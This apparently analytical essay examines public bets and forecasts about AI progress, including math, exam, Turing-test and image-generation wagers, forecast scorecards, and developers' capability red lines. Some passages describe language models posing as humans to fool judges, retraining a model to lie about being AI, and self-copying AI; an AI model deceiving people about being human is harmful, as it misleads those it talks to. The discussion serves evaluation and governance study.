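By 2025 Besiroglu was betting on rapid progress. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms of his bet with Litt. Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, the best AI models can write number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, published in 2025. The models must do this without detailed guidance and for no more than $100,000 of computing per paper, a rough guess at what a paper costs when a top mathematician writes it. One good paper isn't enough unless it is as extraordinary as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

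Litt himself is the judge. He wrote on the same page that he wasn't sure how to rule if AI could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not others, and that he intended to favor Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear.

In February 2026, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose. Marginal Revolution's post *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes him as saying that he had misjudged what even existing models could do. He was prompted partly by First Proof, a test in which mathematicians published ten results they had proved, without releasing the proofs, and gave AI companies a week to prove them. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, OpenAI's model appeared to prove five and Google's six, although experts disagreed about one of Google's. Litt said the models did better than he had expected but also produced thousands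 of pages of garbage.

In April, traders on Besiroglu's page still gave Litt a 37% chance of winning. He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had produced significant new results on several long-standing problems. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that the *Annals* had not yet accepted any paper written by AI, though Litt expected AI to reach the standard very soon. His concession is good evidence of what a well-informed skeptic came to expect, but it does not prove that AI had met the bet's terms by August 2026.

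*A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), a September essay, describes AI systems as "autonomously resolving major open questions", which is close to what Litt had bet against 18 months earlier.

### Caplan's chances before and after GPT-4

By 30 January 2029, Caplan has to give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each exam and needs an A or A- on at least five. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist, who can throw out an exam and replace it with an older one. Each man staked $500, so the break-even probability is 50%. Barnett paid his share in advance.

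After GPT-4 got an A, Caplan wrote that he would have expected an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. An AI with a 50% chance of an A on each of six exams would get at least five A's about 11% of the time (7 in 64), so the expectation he remembered gave him about an 89% chance of winning the bet. This is reasonably close to the 95% base rate he had cited before the result, so hindsight doesn't seem to have distorted his memory very much.

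The 10 to 15% chance that he still gave himself corresponds to an AI with roughly a 90% chance of an A on each exam. (Both calculations treat the exams as independent, although the same grader marks all of them.)

Caplan had good financial reasons not to concede. Under his published terms, winning would leave him $1,000 better off than losing, so even a 10 to 15% chance of winning was worth $100 to $150. He also pointed out that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. He could wait honestly because he had said openly that he would probably lose. In early 2025, traders on a related Manifold question gave him a 7% chance of winning.

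### What the losers did

| Bet | Skeptic's stake | Skeptic's possible winnings | Skeptic's break-even probability | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu against Tomás B., to January 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% | Skeptics conceded in 2023 and paid |
| Barnett and Besiroglu against Helm-Burger, to January 2030 | $500 | $1,500 | 25% | Skeptics conceded in 2023 and paid |
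| Caplan against Barnett, to January 2029 | $500 | $500 | 50% | Not yet due; Caplan has expected to lose since 2023 |
| Litt against Besiroglu, to March 2030 | $750 | $250 | 75% | Litt conceded in August 2026 |

Barnett, Besiroglu and Litt conceded years before the final deadlines, without disputing the terms. Barnett and Besiroglu had changed sides by the time they made their later bets. Barnett bet against Caplan two months after writing that he would probably lose the bet he had made as a skeptic.

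After GPT-4 got the top score on a new exam, Caplan called it "the real deal" and gave up both his forecast and his reliance on base rates. When he announced the bet, a reader had warned him that someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world.

Barnett's first reaction in 2022 looked more like goalpost shifting. He said he had mainly learned that MATH was easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. One of his opponents offered to let him replace MATH with something closer to what he had thought it measured and make a second bet at the same odds. Barnett declined because he knew of no good replacement and had been too careless the first time. His reason for discounting MATH was sound, since anyone could check how easy the problems were, but by declining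 he missed a chance to show that he would accept a harder test.

Barnett moved his forecasts after losing. His median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams went from about 2030 to 2025, and for one that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. One reader thought he should have moved them much further after losing so quickly. Barnett replied that regulation, war and other delays could separate impressive software from a transformed world. He had already written, when he took the bets, that there was a huge gap between good benchmark scores and large economic effects, so he didn't come up with this distinction after losing.

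Litt told Be Giant that he had expected an AI able to write one *Annals* paper to be able to write any of them. Instead, the models became very good at a small part of what mathematicians do, and their superhuman knowledge made up for human skills they still lacked. Litt could have argued that this wasn't the ability he had bet against, but he had already said he would favor Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear, and he kept his word.

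Litt also said that his misjudgment was clearer in the mood of his earlier comments than in their content, which was mostly cautious. Commentators often sound dismissive but include enough qualifications to defend themselves if they turn out to be wrong. Litt couldn't easily do this because his 3:1 odds were on record.

### Does betting keep people honest?

The bettors who lost admitted their mistakes far more readily than most of Tetlock's experts did. But people who offer public bets may already be unusually willing to admit mistakes, and a handful of cases without a comparison group can't show whether betting made the difference. The bettors also had little to gain from cheating. Caplan and Litt each judged their own bet, and being unfairly strict would have saved either of them a few hundred dollars while risking a reputation worth much more. They might have behaved differently with far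 larger sums at stake.

There is less reason to think that betting makes people careful before they bet. Barnett didn't look through the MATH problems until he was already in danger of losing. He was shocked to find that he had reasoned poorly about almost every milestone, and said that anyone familiar with the benchmarks could probably have noticed this.

One LessWrong commenter dismissed $1,000 as no real stake. Another replied that they knew people for whom $1,000 would once have been nearly lifesaving. Barnett worried more about his reputation than the money, and feared that people would use the bet to say he had been deeply wrong. For a public commentator, the embarrassment of losing probably matters more than the money.

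Who wins also depends on who chooses to bet. The person who offers a bet writes the terms, and the people most likely to accept are those who spot a mistake in them. Barnett and Besiroglu's loss is therefore evidence that Tomás B. and Helm-Burger understood AI better than they did, but weaker evidence that most people on LessWrong did.

### The offer to Elon Musk

In 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of AI hype, responded with a $100,000 bet. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he listed five tests and said that an AGI would have to pass at least three:

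- watch a movie and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives
- read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the money, and other experts brought the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet on his website, next to an older bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) wrote on 3 June, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, that Musk had not replied. They argued that he should either accept or admit that his predictions were just hunches.

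Musk had said "most likely", which implies a probability above 50%, so even odds should have appealed to him if he accepted the tests. But he may have thought that an AGI needn't be able to cook, or he may not have wanted to give his critics publicity. Wadhwa and Marcus acknowledged that the money meant little to him. If he would have ignored the offer whether or not he believed his prediction, his silence isn't evidence of what he believed.

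The offer was more useful as a record of what Marcus believed than as a bet. Even without a reply from Musk, readers can see which five tests Marcus would accept and compare his later statements about AGI with them.

The small number of people who accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's offer proves little, for a different reason. One reader was surprised that so few of the many LessWrong members who expected AGI soon had accepted, and wondered whether they believed what they said. But the post that provoked the offer had given dangerous AI only a little over a 30% chance. To expect a profit, someone accepting the bet needed more than a 50% chance of winning by 2026, or more than 75% by 2030. Barnett replied that the milestones were much easier than AGI, so people who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a far higher one. Several commenters disagreed because they thought an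 AI could become dangerous through its skill with software before it could drive or wash dishes, so they could refuse the bet without contradicting themselves.

### Money that arrives too late

Helm-Burger stood to make $500 on a stake of $1,500, a return of 33% over nearly eight years. If he had set the stake aside for that time, he would have given up about $690 in interest at 5% a year, so he would have lost out even if he had been certain to win. Bettors who trust each other to pay can avoid this by keeping their money until the result is known. Barnett and Besiroglu also offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts.

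Critics of the pair's offer also objected that people learn from a bet too late, since those worried about AI need to know about the danger before the milestones arrive. The early concessions partly answer this objection. Barnett conceded after 11 months and Litt after less than 18, and both had said some months earlier that they expected to lose, so other people could learn from those statements long before the deadlines.

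Bets on catastrophe have a worse problem, because anyone who won by predicting it would be dead or have no use for the money. Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this in their bet on whether the world will end by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky has to pay him back with winnings if the world survives. One LessWrong commenter proposed that Barnett and Besiroglu similarly pay $1,000 at the start and get $4,000 back after three years. Leaving interest aside, the borrower would expect to gain only if they thought the chance of catastrophe was above 75%.

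But this kind of bet is effectively a loan, so the terms depend on more than the two sides' beliefs. Someone who expects the world to end could borrow more cheaply from a bank, and someone who is short of cash might accept the money without expecting a catastrophe. The lender also has to trust the borrower to save enough to repay a debt that the borrower doesn't expect to fall due. A simpler solution is to bet on something that would happen before a catastrophe. One person who accepted the 2022 offer didn't want payment in advance because they were betting only that AI would have made frightening progress by the deadline, and they expected to be alive to collect.

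## Who decides whether a milestone has been reached

Before anyone can collect on a bet or score a forecast, somebody has to decide whether the event happened. Resolution criteria can be literal enough for any stranger to apply, or they can require an adjudicator to interpret what the bettors meant. Literal criteria can accidentally give the wrong answer, while an adjudicator with discretion can change the standard.

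In December 2025, *Time* magazine chose the "Architects of AI" as its Person of the Year. On the prediction market Polymarket alone, people had bet more than $6 million that AI would be on the cover. 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year* reports that Polymarket and its rival Kalshi both ruled against everyone who had picked "AI", because the people who build AI are not AI. A more flexible judge could have paid these bettors for foreseeing the theme, but anyone who had bet against them because of the exact wording would then have had a fair complaint.

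Literal criteria can also miss the event they are meant to detect. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) define a crash as two of three things happening by the end of 2026: OpenAI's annual revenue is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter. These figures leave little to argue about, but if AI shares lost most of their value while customers kept paying, that would not count as a crash. Remmelt and Marcus acknowledged that good criteria for a crash are hard to find.

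### Rules for a bet that runs until 2029

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing, who proposed it in 1950, did not specify how long the conversation should last or how expert the judge should be. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had to settle both when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the test by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

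Three judges interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each judge talks to each candidate for two hours, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may invent their life stories. To pass, the computer has to do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human
- get a median rank at least as high as that of two of the three people, after each judge has ranked the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human)

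Ranking in the top two is harder than convincing two judges. If the judges cannot tell the four candidates apart and each picks one at random as the machine, the computer would convince at least two judges 84% of the time. It would finish in the top two only somewhat more than half the time, even with ties counting in its favor. So a computer that imitates humans perfectly could still fail a trial by chance.

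Each session has at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. Kurzweil can call extra sessions before 2029 if he raises the money, though the foundation can stop after two. A computer with a 30% chance of passing each session would have about a 66% chance of passing at least one of three.

In the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, a committee of three will choose the judges and work out the details. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. Kurzweil and Kapor can change the general rules only if the rules prove inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out, or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. It is a good sign that none of these reasons depends on who is winning, though "unfair" is broad enough to justify changing almost any rule.

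### Five-minute tests

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, have run a series of shorter tests.

| Test | Set-up | AI | How often judges thought the AI was human | How often judges thought the people were human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Public online game | GPT-4, with its best prompt | 49.7% | 66% |
| 2024 | Five minutes with one partner | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% |
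| 2025 | Five minutes with a person and an AI at once | GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% | 27% |

In 2023, Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 fell short of people in a Turing test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they said it passed, because judges took it for a human 54% of the time. GPT-4 was still 13 points behind the human participants, compared with 16 points the year before. It might well have failed a test like Kurzweil's, which ranks the computer against people.

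Jones and Bergen (2025) reported a much stronger result in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge talked to a person and an AI at the same time and decided which was the person. The experiment was preregistered and run on two separate groups. When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, judges picked it over the real person almost three times out of four. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same persona, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

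This does not mean that Kurzweil has won, because his judges would talk to the computer for 24 times as long, and Kapor or his nominee would help choose them. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more rounds, were better at spotting the AI. Judges in that test relied mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%). Even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, convinced 22 or 23% of judges that it was human in each of the three tests, so some people are very easy to fool in a five-minute conversation.

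### Models trained to admit that they are AI

In the 2025 test, GPT-4o served as a baseline without the humanlike persona. Judges took it for the human only 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, so the test measured something other than capability. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o had different prompts as well as being different models, but the prompt probably accounts for much of the gap between their results.

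A chatbot trained to admit to being an AI would fail as soon as a judge asked whether it was one. Without that training, a very capable model would still have to hide how fast it writes and how much it knows. Kurzweil's rules allow fictional histories and state that the computer is "intended" to respond in as human a way as possible, so somebody has to supply a model that will lie for two hours at a time. If nobody does, Kapor could win the bet in 2029 even if computers are more intelligent than the judges by then. Kurzweil can choose the computer, so he could enter an openly available model retrained to pose as a human.

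Forecasters disagree about how likely Kurzweil is to win. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60% chance. In October, the Metaculus crowd gave him 85% on a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. A Kapor win would have a surprisal of 1.3 bits under the Manifold forecast and 2.7 bits under the Metaculus forecast.

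Part of the gap may come from the three months between the two figures. Under the Manifold question's explicit rules, only an announcement by the Long Now Foundation counts, not the result of any other Turing test, which reminds traders that the formal test could go wrong for reasons unrelated to AI. Traders also have little incentive to correct the price, since one who thought Kurzweil's chance was 85% would expect to gain only 42% over more than four years.

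Metaculus forecasters were also less confident that an AI would soon pass a long Turing test with well-informed, adversarial judges. Their median date was May 2029, so they thought it only slightly more likely than not by the end of that year. Kurzweil's two-hour interviews seem to be a test of this kind, yet the forecast for his bet was 85%. Different people answered the two questions (175 for one and 525 for the other), and small differences in wording may also matter.

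### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Four of the tasks come from the offer to Musk (the movie, the novel, the bug-free code and the computer-checkable proofs), but the bet leaves out cooking and other physical tasks. The remaining six are:

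- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries

Brundage needs at least one of the last three tasks to win, because the list has only seven others. His chances therefore depend heavily on the judges' taste. The judges can't wait for real prizes, since the Nobel committees often take decades to recognize a discovery.

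Marcus and Brundage deliberately gave the judges broad discretion. They will jointly choose a panel, whose members may consult anyone and take months to decide. A task counts if AI could do it at a modest cost, which they put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. Brundage therefore won't lose merely because no company saw a market for AI that does one of the tasks, such as writing obituaries. But the judges may have to guess the result of an experiment that nobody has run. They can also decide whether the systems are general enough, since ten completely separate programs would not count.

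The two men have since clarified two tasks, though the judges still make the final decision. The obituaries must match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. Daniel Litt, the mathematician who bet against Besiroglu, raised concerns about the proofs task and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had designed it. The AI now has to convert proofs from 20 papers into a form a computer can check, and get all 20 right. The papers must rely on mathematics already available in that form, or close to it. This makes them easier than arbitrary papers, but a system that succeeded on 95% of such papers would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

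If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage picks. Both men have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result only decides who chooses the charity. The odds are therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they would be in an ordinary bet, where they would imply that he thought his chance of winning was above 91%.

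The bet is still open. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. At the end of that year, Taylor judged in *2025 in AI predictions* that AI could perhaps do the reading task but not four of the ten tasks. Her count is now out of date because AI has since improved quickly, especially at mathematics.

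In June 2026, the bet's page still named no judges. The criteria are so loose that the choice of judges will largely determine the standard, and each man will find it harder to agree to a neutral panel once he can see who is likely to win.

### A victory claimed three years early

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon follow complicated instructions. The best model of the time, DALL-E 2, tended to put the right objects in the wrong places. When prompted for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought fixing this would require something close to human-level AI.

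Alexander and his opponent agreed on five prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, a model could draw at least three of the five scenes "correct in every particular" in at least one of its ten attempts. The writer Gwern would decide any dispute.

Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he counted three scenes as correct. For one that was supposed to show a robot farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, he accepted the robot as "sort of" a farmer because it wore a little hat, and argued that swapping in a robot had made the task harder. He had been much stricter with other models. He gave DALL-E 2 no credit for a farmer standing in front of a cathedral instead of inside it, and he didn't count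 a correct picture from another Google model because it was the eleventh attempt.

Readers objected to Alexander's claim, and Edwin Chen, the head of the data-labeling company Surge AI, had his staff grade the pictures. They accepted one scene. In the others, they thought the bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, and the basketball was closer to orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

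In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen (2024) tested newer models and again ruled against Scott Alexander, with a score of two scenes out of five. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) had given a 90% chance that a model would succeed in 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The ruling therefore had a surprisal of 3.3 bits, but it's unclear how much of that was about AI, because the forecasters also had to predict how strict Chen would be. Traders elsewhere, who had given Alexander a 62% chance of winning, were outraged, and one called Chen an asshole.

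By December 2024, Alexander thought a newer version of Imagen had gotten three scenes right. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post, also called the pictures fairly convincing, but warned that Chen was "a very strict grader" who might not think the basketball was red enough. Alexander tried to contact Chen but got no answer. This time he let the bet run to its deadline instead of ruling in his own favor.

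On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model drew all five scenes correctly on its first try. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Chen might have disagreed about the basketball, but Alexander needed only three scenes and had four others. Alexander also came to think that Chen had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence.

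People still argued about what an undisputed result meant. Gary Marcus complained in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander had gone after "a rando" and made it sound as if this answered Marcus's objections. One reader replied that Alexander had bet against Vitor, not Marcus, and had settled his disagreement with Vitor.

Marcus's better argument was that developers can train models on well-known examples, and the five prompts had been public for three years. Alexander himself tried a new, harder prompt, for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, and reported that the model still couldn't get it quite right.

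### Ajeya Cotra's ten forecasts

Many forecasters grade their own predictions, with no opponent to object if they are too generous. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. In August she published her interim verdicts (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

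| Category | Task at about 80% | Verdict | Task at about 20% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Nowhere near |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Not yet, but close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
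| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as one she admires | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit" |

Cotra first thought AI had clearly reached the mathematics paper milestone, because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions and proof-checking software had verified the results. But several people told her that the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper. She replied that she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she made the forecast. She also said AI writing was still so poor that the forecast, read literally, might hold until the end of the year.

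Her reading is plausible, and it counts against her own forecast, since she had given the paper only a 20% chance. But she can't prove what she had in mind in January. She also believes AI could soon advance explosively, which may make her more willing to count a milestone as reached. She could have avoided the problem by writing separate forecasts for the proof and the paper.

Her score depends heavily on the unclear cases. If the year had ended in August and she had counted the party, the story game and the paper as done, AI would have managed four of the five tasks she considered more likely and one of the five harder ones. That is exactly what her probabilities implied, and her average Brier score would have been 0.16. If she had counted none of the three, AI would have managed two of the more likely tasks and none of the harder ones, and her score would have been 0.22.

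In January, Cotra had planned to leave hard cases to friends who understood current AI. In August she got a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. They disagreed about the birthday party. Fable's answer was that AI had probably organized one without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that it probably hadn't happened yet. Fable also counted the four-minute video as done until Cotra asked for specific examples and the two models could find only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

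One forecast also changed between the two posts. In January, Cotra asked for a win rate at Slay the Spire 2 "comparable to a top player". When she quoted the forecast in August, the comparison was with a top player who had been playing for 50 hours, which is an easier standard. AI failed both versions, so the change didn't affect her score.

Cotra entered her predictions for 2025 in the AI Digest survey, and Sage, the team that ran it, decided the results without her input. Like the median participant, she greatly underestimated AI revenue, and she was too optimistic on most benchmarks.

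The outside team could do this because benchmark scores and revenue are easy to look up. Cotra warned that such clear-cut criteria introduce a bias. She had picked her 2026 tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

### Rodney Brooks and the driverless taxi

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most are of the form "no earlier than" a given year. He explains in Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, that he has never changed the original wording or dates and only updates the comments beside them. He thinks the predictions have held up well but were a little too optimistic overall.

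In 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" to his scorecard, which is reprinted with his *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He uses it when something seems to have happened earlier than he predicted but isn't what companies had promised. His main example is his prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo now seems to offer one, but people in a remote control center sometimes tell its cars what to do. Brooks argues that in 2018 everyone understood "self-driving" to mean without such help.

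A commenter in calvinfo's Hacker News discussion *2026 Predictions Scorecard* accused Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering" and cited about 10,000 miles between Waymo's reported disengagements. Another replied that this figure doesn't include remote advice, because a disengagement means that the car has gone back to full manual control. The critic accepted the correction and agreed that a taxi needing help every 10 to 20 minutes wouldn't count as self-driving. Brooks has cited reports of one intervention every mile or two, but a reader in an earlier Hacker News discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), had heard that the distance between interventions was more than 100 miles. Without the true figure, even a neutral judge would have trouble deciding whether Waymo's taxis count as self-driving.

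Brooks has a reasonable case about Waymo, and he could have made the same distinction in 2018. But he reads another prediction much more loosely. He had written that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he says large language models fulfil that prediction, though he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be. If he read this prediction as strictly as he reads "driverless", he could not count language models, because they are a form of deep learning, as his own scorecard explains.

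Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, scored seven more predictions before their dates had arrived. He had said that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He relaxed the definition to include services like Waymo's, which made it easier for the prediction to fail, and concluded that it would still hold. Waymo had served five major cities in 2025 and was aiming for ten in 2026, so it would need to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. His argument is convincing, and he was right to test his prediction against the weaker definition. But under that definition, his 2032 prediction has probably failed already, and he still lists it as open.

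By Brooks's own account, six of the seven early verdicts were in his favor. The exception was a prediction that tourists would be flying to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. He wrote that he had been too optimistic about it, although a few paragraphs earlier he had introduced it as one of two predictions that had proved correct. An outside scorer would probably have caught the contradiction.

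Some readers have urged Brooks to put his predictions on a third-party platform such as Metaculus. That would settle who judges them, but someone would first have to define "driverless", and a yes-or-no verdict would lack the detailed reasoning in his yearly essays.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI systems might come to automate AI research. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places one year after publication would happen after about 18 months.

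Readers found problems with this grading. One pointed out that the scenario has the leading company keep powerful models to itself for months, while real companies seemed to be releasing theirs much sooner. An author agreed and apologized for forgetting to mention it. Another reader noticed that no AI system yet seemed to have the abilities of Agent-1, the first important model in the story, and asked how the authors could call the predictions about it mostly correct.

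A third reader was surprised by the low score for how much AI speeds up programmers. An author explained that they had written *AI 2027* before METR published its trial in which AI slowed developers down, so their estimate for early 2025 had been too high. They thought the real speedup had only just reached that estimate by late 2025. The score therefore showed almost no progress even though AI had improved during the year, which the author called "arguably" too harsh. The authors could have published two scores, one against their original numbers and one against a corrected starting point.

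A trader on Manifold (2025) set up an independent scorecard for the scenario and left out anything the public couldn't check, such as whether OpenAI had a secret model like Agent-1. This makes the verdicts more reliable, but because hidden models are central to the plot, it also leaves some of the most important claims untested. The trader also had to add clarifications after trading began, such as how to identify the leading company if it belongs to a larger corporation.

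Outsiders also make debatable judgments. In her review of 2025, Taylor graded predictions by dozens of people, including a failed one of her own, and found that most of those about 2025 had overestimated AI. She cautioned that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make bold short-term predictions.

One prediction Taylor graded came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked it "false in the relevant sense" and ruled out lines of code as a measure. She had good reason to, since a program can produce many lines that matter little. But Amodei could easily have meant lines of code, and by choosing a different measure after the deadline, Taylor used the same kind of discretion that critics object to in Brooks.

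## What a capability red line commits its author to

A developer that promises to hold back any model able to design a dangerous virus commits itself to an action, without predicting that such a model will exist. It can keep or break that promise, whereas Amodei's statement about how much code AI would write could turn out right or wrong. The promise isn't tested until a model comes close to being able to design such a virus.

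The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, includes both a forecast and a possible red line about AI's ability to copy itself. Its organizers cite a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation that gave 2027 as the median forecast for when AI will be able to copy itself and spread across the internet. As a possible red line, they suggest a ban on building AI systems that can copy themselves without explicit human authorization. If such a system appears in 2027, the median forecast will have been accurate, and whoever built the system will have crossed the proposed line. If none appears by then, the forecast will have been too early, but that won't show whether developers would have obeyed a ban.

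A promise to delay a model if it reaches a capability threshold has a low expected cost when the developer thinks the model is unlikely to reach it. Suppose a delay would cost the developer $100 million. If the developer thinks its next model has a 5% chance of reaching the threshold, the promise has an expected cost of $5 million. Once early tests raise that chance to 80%, the expected cost rises to $80 million, and the developer has a strong reason to look for another way to read the promise.

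### Three meanings of "red line"

People use "red line" to mean an act that nobody may commit, a capability that must trigger a response, or a harm that must never happen.

In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. This red line forbids an act, so a government would cross it by handing control to an AI, no matter how capable the AI was.

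OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is mostly about capabilities. A model reaches one of its thresholds if it can give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, so it would break its promise if it released the model without the safeguards, but not merely because the model had gained this ability.

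Almost everyone would agree to a red line against starting an epidemic with the help of AI, but no single developer can guarantee that it won't be crossed, because the culprit might use another company's model. The line is also useless as a trigger for precautions, since the epidemic would already have begun.

A headline announcing that a model has "crossed a red line" could therefore refer to a violation, a planned safety upgrade or a disaster. The Global Call's organizers also mix these meanings. They define red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", but their example of a company already applying one is OpenAI's promise to halt development of models above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. That promise allows such a model once the safeguards are good enough, whereas an absolute ban would never allow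 it.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

A developer might promise, "If one of our models can run phone scams as well as a skilled criminal, we will not release it until we have adequate safeguards." The developer could still reinterpret every part of that promise, however firm it sounds.

| Part | How the developer could get around it | A stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Compare the model with the world's best scammers instead of typical ones | The model talks 10% of volunteers out of their (fake) card details |
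| Test | Test the model with its usual refusals switched on | Outside testers make 200 calls with the refusals switched off |
| Margin | Treat 9.9% as safe and keep improving the model after the test | The response begins at 5%, and the testers return every three months |
| Response | Call a launch to 10,000 customers a "trial", or count a warning message as a safeguard | No customer uses the model until testers fail to get a scam out of it in 1,000 attempts |
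| Decision-maker | Leave the ruling to the executive in charge of the launch | A named safety officer makes the ruling and publishes the reasons |
| Amendment clause | Raise the threshold to 20% after the model scores 12% | A change applies only to models whose training starts after it |

The margin is easy to overlook. Suppose the model succeeds in 16 of 200 calls, or 8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 12%, so the true rate could already exceed the 10% threshold. The model may also improve before the next test if its developer trains it further or gives it better tools. Starting the response at 5% would allow for sampling error or for a doubling of the success rate between tests, but not fully for both.

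Real thresholds often depend on a comparison, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of verb. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. If it used current tools as the baseline instead, each new model might add only a little help, and these small gains could together enable novices to make a weapon without any model crossing the threshold.

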